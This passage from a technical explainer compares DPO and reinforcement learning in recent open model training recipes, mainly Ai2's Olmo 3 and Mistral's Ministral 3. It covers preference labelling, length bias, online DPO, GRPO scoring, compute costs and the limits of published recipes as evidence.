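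Both models in the comparison had the same number of reinforcement learning steps, but one also had a DPO stage. The results from Olmo 3.1 show that scores keep rising with more steps, so a fairer comparison would give the other model extra reinforcement learning equal in compute to the DPO stage. Both models also started from an SFT model trained largely on stronger models' traces, but DPO added traces from Qwen3 32B, while reinforcement learning used only the model's own traces.

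One result suggests that DPO did more than make the model settle on answers it could already find. Ai2 sampled up to 32 solutions to each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any was right. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model by this measure too, even though its outputs were less varied. A change in tone alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but longer or more persistent reasoning might.

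### Labels from a judge and labels from the generator

Ai2 compared the two ways of labelling pairs on a 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that answers without a separate reasoning trace. The average scores cover nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average | BigBench-Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| Judge, with newer generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
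| Judge, with weak generators added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Larger model over smaller | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The second row was disappointing because the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2, had already reached 55.5. Ai2 thinks the newer generators were all so good that the response the judge rated highest hardly differed from the rest. Ai2 fixed this by deliberately including bad responses.

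The judge's labels and the generator labels then gave nearly equal averages, but generator labels helped more with maths, while the judge's labels did less damage to instruction following. The combination did well on both. Its lead in the average looks larger than it is, because more than two thirds of its advantage over generator labels comes from BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Without that benchmark, the last three rows average 57.9, 58.6 and 59.5.

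Ai2's generator labels used Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B with thinking turned off. Curci and colleagues listed the same two models among the single pairs that brought little or no average benefit. Ai2 gained 5.7 points with them, so the choice of generators alone doesn't determine the benefit. The students, prompts and benchmarks also differed, and any of these could explain part of the disagreement.

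Both kinds of data had an obvious length bias. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat model, Ai2 kept only conversational pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This made responses shorter and lowered maths scores after DPO, but the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, Ai2 explains that reinforcement learning cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit more useful work into the limit. Ai2 did not limit length differences when filtering the thinking pairs, and it regards extra length as useful for reasoning.

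### Pairs from the model in training

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) puts DPO last. Mistral AI trained reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters using SFT, then GRPO, then online DPO. In online DPO, the current model writes both responses in each pair, and new pairs keep arriving as it changes. A reward model estimates the probability p that one response is better than the other, and the loss uses this probability instead of a fixed label. In its simplest form, such a loss is

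$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where m is the margin of the first response over the second. As with the split votes described earlier, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, where σ(m) equals p.

Mistral deletes the reasoning before the reward model scores a response, so the label reflects only which final answer reads better. If the loss also covers the reasoning tokens, training could make a sound trace less likely because the answer after it was curt. Scores on chat benchmarks rose substantially for the 8B and 14B models. The 3B model did not gain significantly on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations, and Mistral released the DPO version. The published comparison covers only chat benchmarks, so the last stage's effect on accuracy in maths or code is unknown from it.

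### Fixed pairs and fresh traces

Fixed pairs can't correct a fault that develops during training if none of their traces contains it. Suppose DPO on the ticket traces leads a model to write "let me check" six times in a row. No trace in the dataset does this, so no label discourages it. If new traces are sampled from the model during training, the habit appears in them and a labeller can mark it down. Mistral handles endless repetition this way, automatically treating any response stuck in a loop as the loser. *Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version, but it gives no figures.

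Fresh pairs also remove the generator's identity as a clue, since the same model writes both responses. The labeller's tastes still influence which response is preferred, and the pairs can't correct a habit that appears equally in both. Iterative DPO is a compromise in which developers sample a large batch of pairs, train on it, and repeat with the updated model. Each round can catch problems that arose in the previous one, but requires more sampling and labelling.

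Reinforcement learning with an answer checker does not reward style directly. GRPO scores each trace against the average of its group. If two of eight traces are correct, Ai2's version gives those two a value of +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct, every value is zero and Ai2 discards the group. Two correct ticket traces that differ only in tone would therefore give the model no reason to favor either one, whereas DPO learns from any pair a developer labels. Style can still change when a group contains both correct and incorrect traces, for example if longer traces are correct more often. Style can also affect the reward when a judge model supplies it, as one did for Ai2's chat prompts.

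The model also learns nothing from this kind of training when all eight traces are wrong. Fixed pairs from a stronger model can still help then, which may be one reason the two methods worked well together in Olmo 3.

Larger groups of samples are more likely to contain a useful contrast. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, two samples contain one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, while eight samples contain at least one of each 57% of the time. But larger groups also take more compute. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the compute used by older reinforcement learning to its extra networks. GRPO needs no critic network and a program can check the answers, so the main use of compute is now generating the traces.

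The DPO stage for the 7B Olmo 3 Think model used 32 GPUs and made one pass through 300,000 traces that other models had already written. Ai2 could reuse those traces for every trial run. The reinforcement learning stage used at least 717,000 new traces, or more than 7 billion tokens at the reported average length. It took 72 GPUs about 15 days, though a later repeat with better software took 6. Generating the traces for reinforcement learning took about 14 times as much computing power as training on them.

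Few studies directly compare the accuracy of DPO and reinforcement learning. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and programming, but its models are now several generations old. In Ai2's newer comparison, DPO alone had a higher average score than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, though the two were nearly level on AIME 2025 and reinforcement learning was far ahead on instruction following.

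### Limits of recipes as evidence

Developers tune the stages of a recipe to work together. Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, then picked checkpoints by benchmark scores and informal "vibe tests". Such selection tends to inflate the measured improvement, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. In Ai2's experiments on the chat model, performance on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising, so a different stopping point would have changed what DPO appeared to be good for.

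Developers rarely publish their failures. Ai2 is more open than most, reporting a judge pipeline that didn't work and that adding more coding prompts made the chat model worse at coding. Even so, it couldn't test every choice in its reinforcement learning stage, and it reused the 7B model's prompts for the 32B model. Li and colleagues recommend checking what is disclosed about each layer of a recipe and what remains confounded. Most closed laboratories don't disclose their preference pairs, so the public evidence comes largely from smaller, open models.

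Released checkpoints let outsiders test individual training stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 choose between risky options. It found no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggests that the initial SFT stage may account for most of the difference between the thinking and chat models. Ai2's pairs weren't designed to change attitudes to risk, so this result is weak evidence about pairs that target a habit of reasoning. A researcher could test that more directly by running the crossed test of style and correctness described earlier on the same checkpoints, with the DPO model as the policy and the SFT model as the reference.
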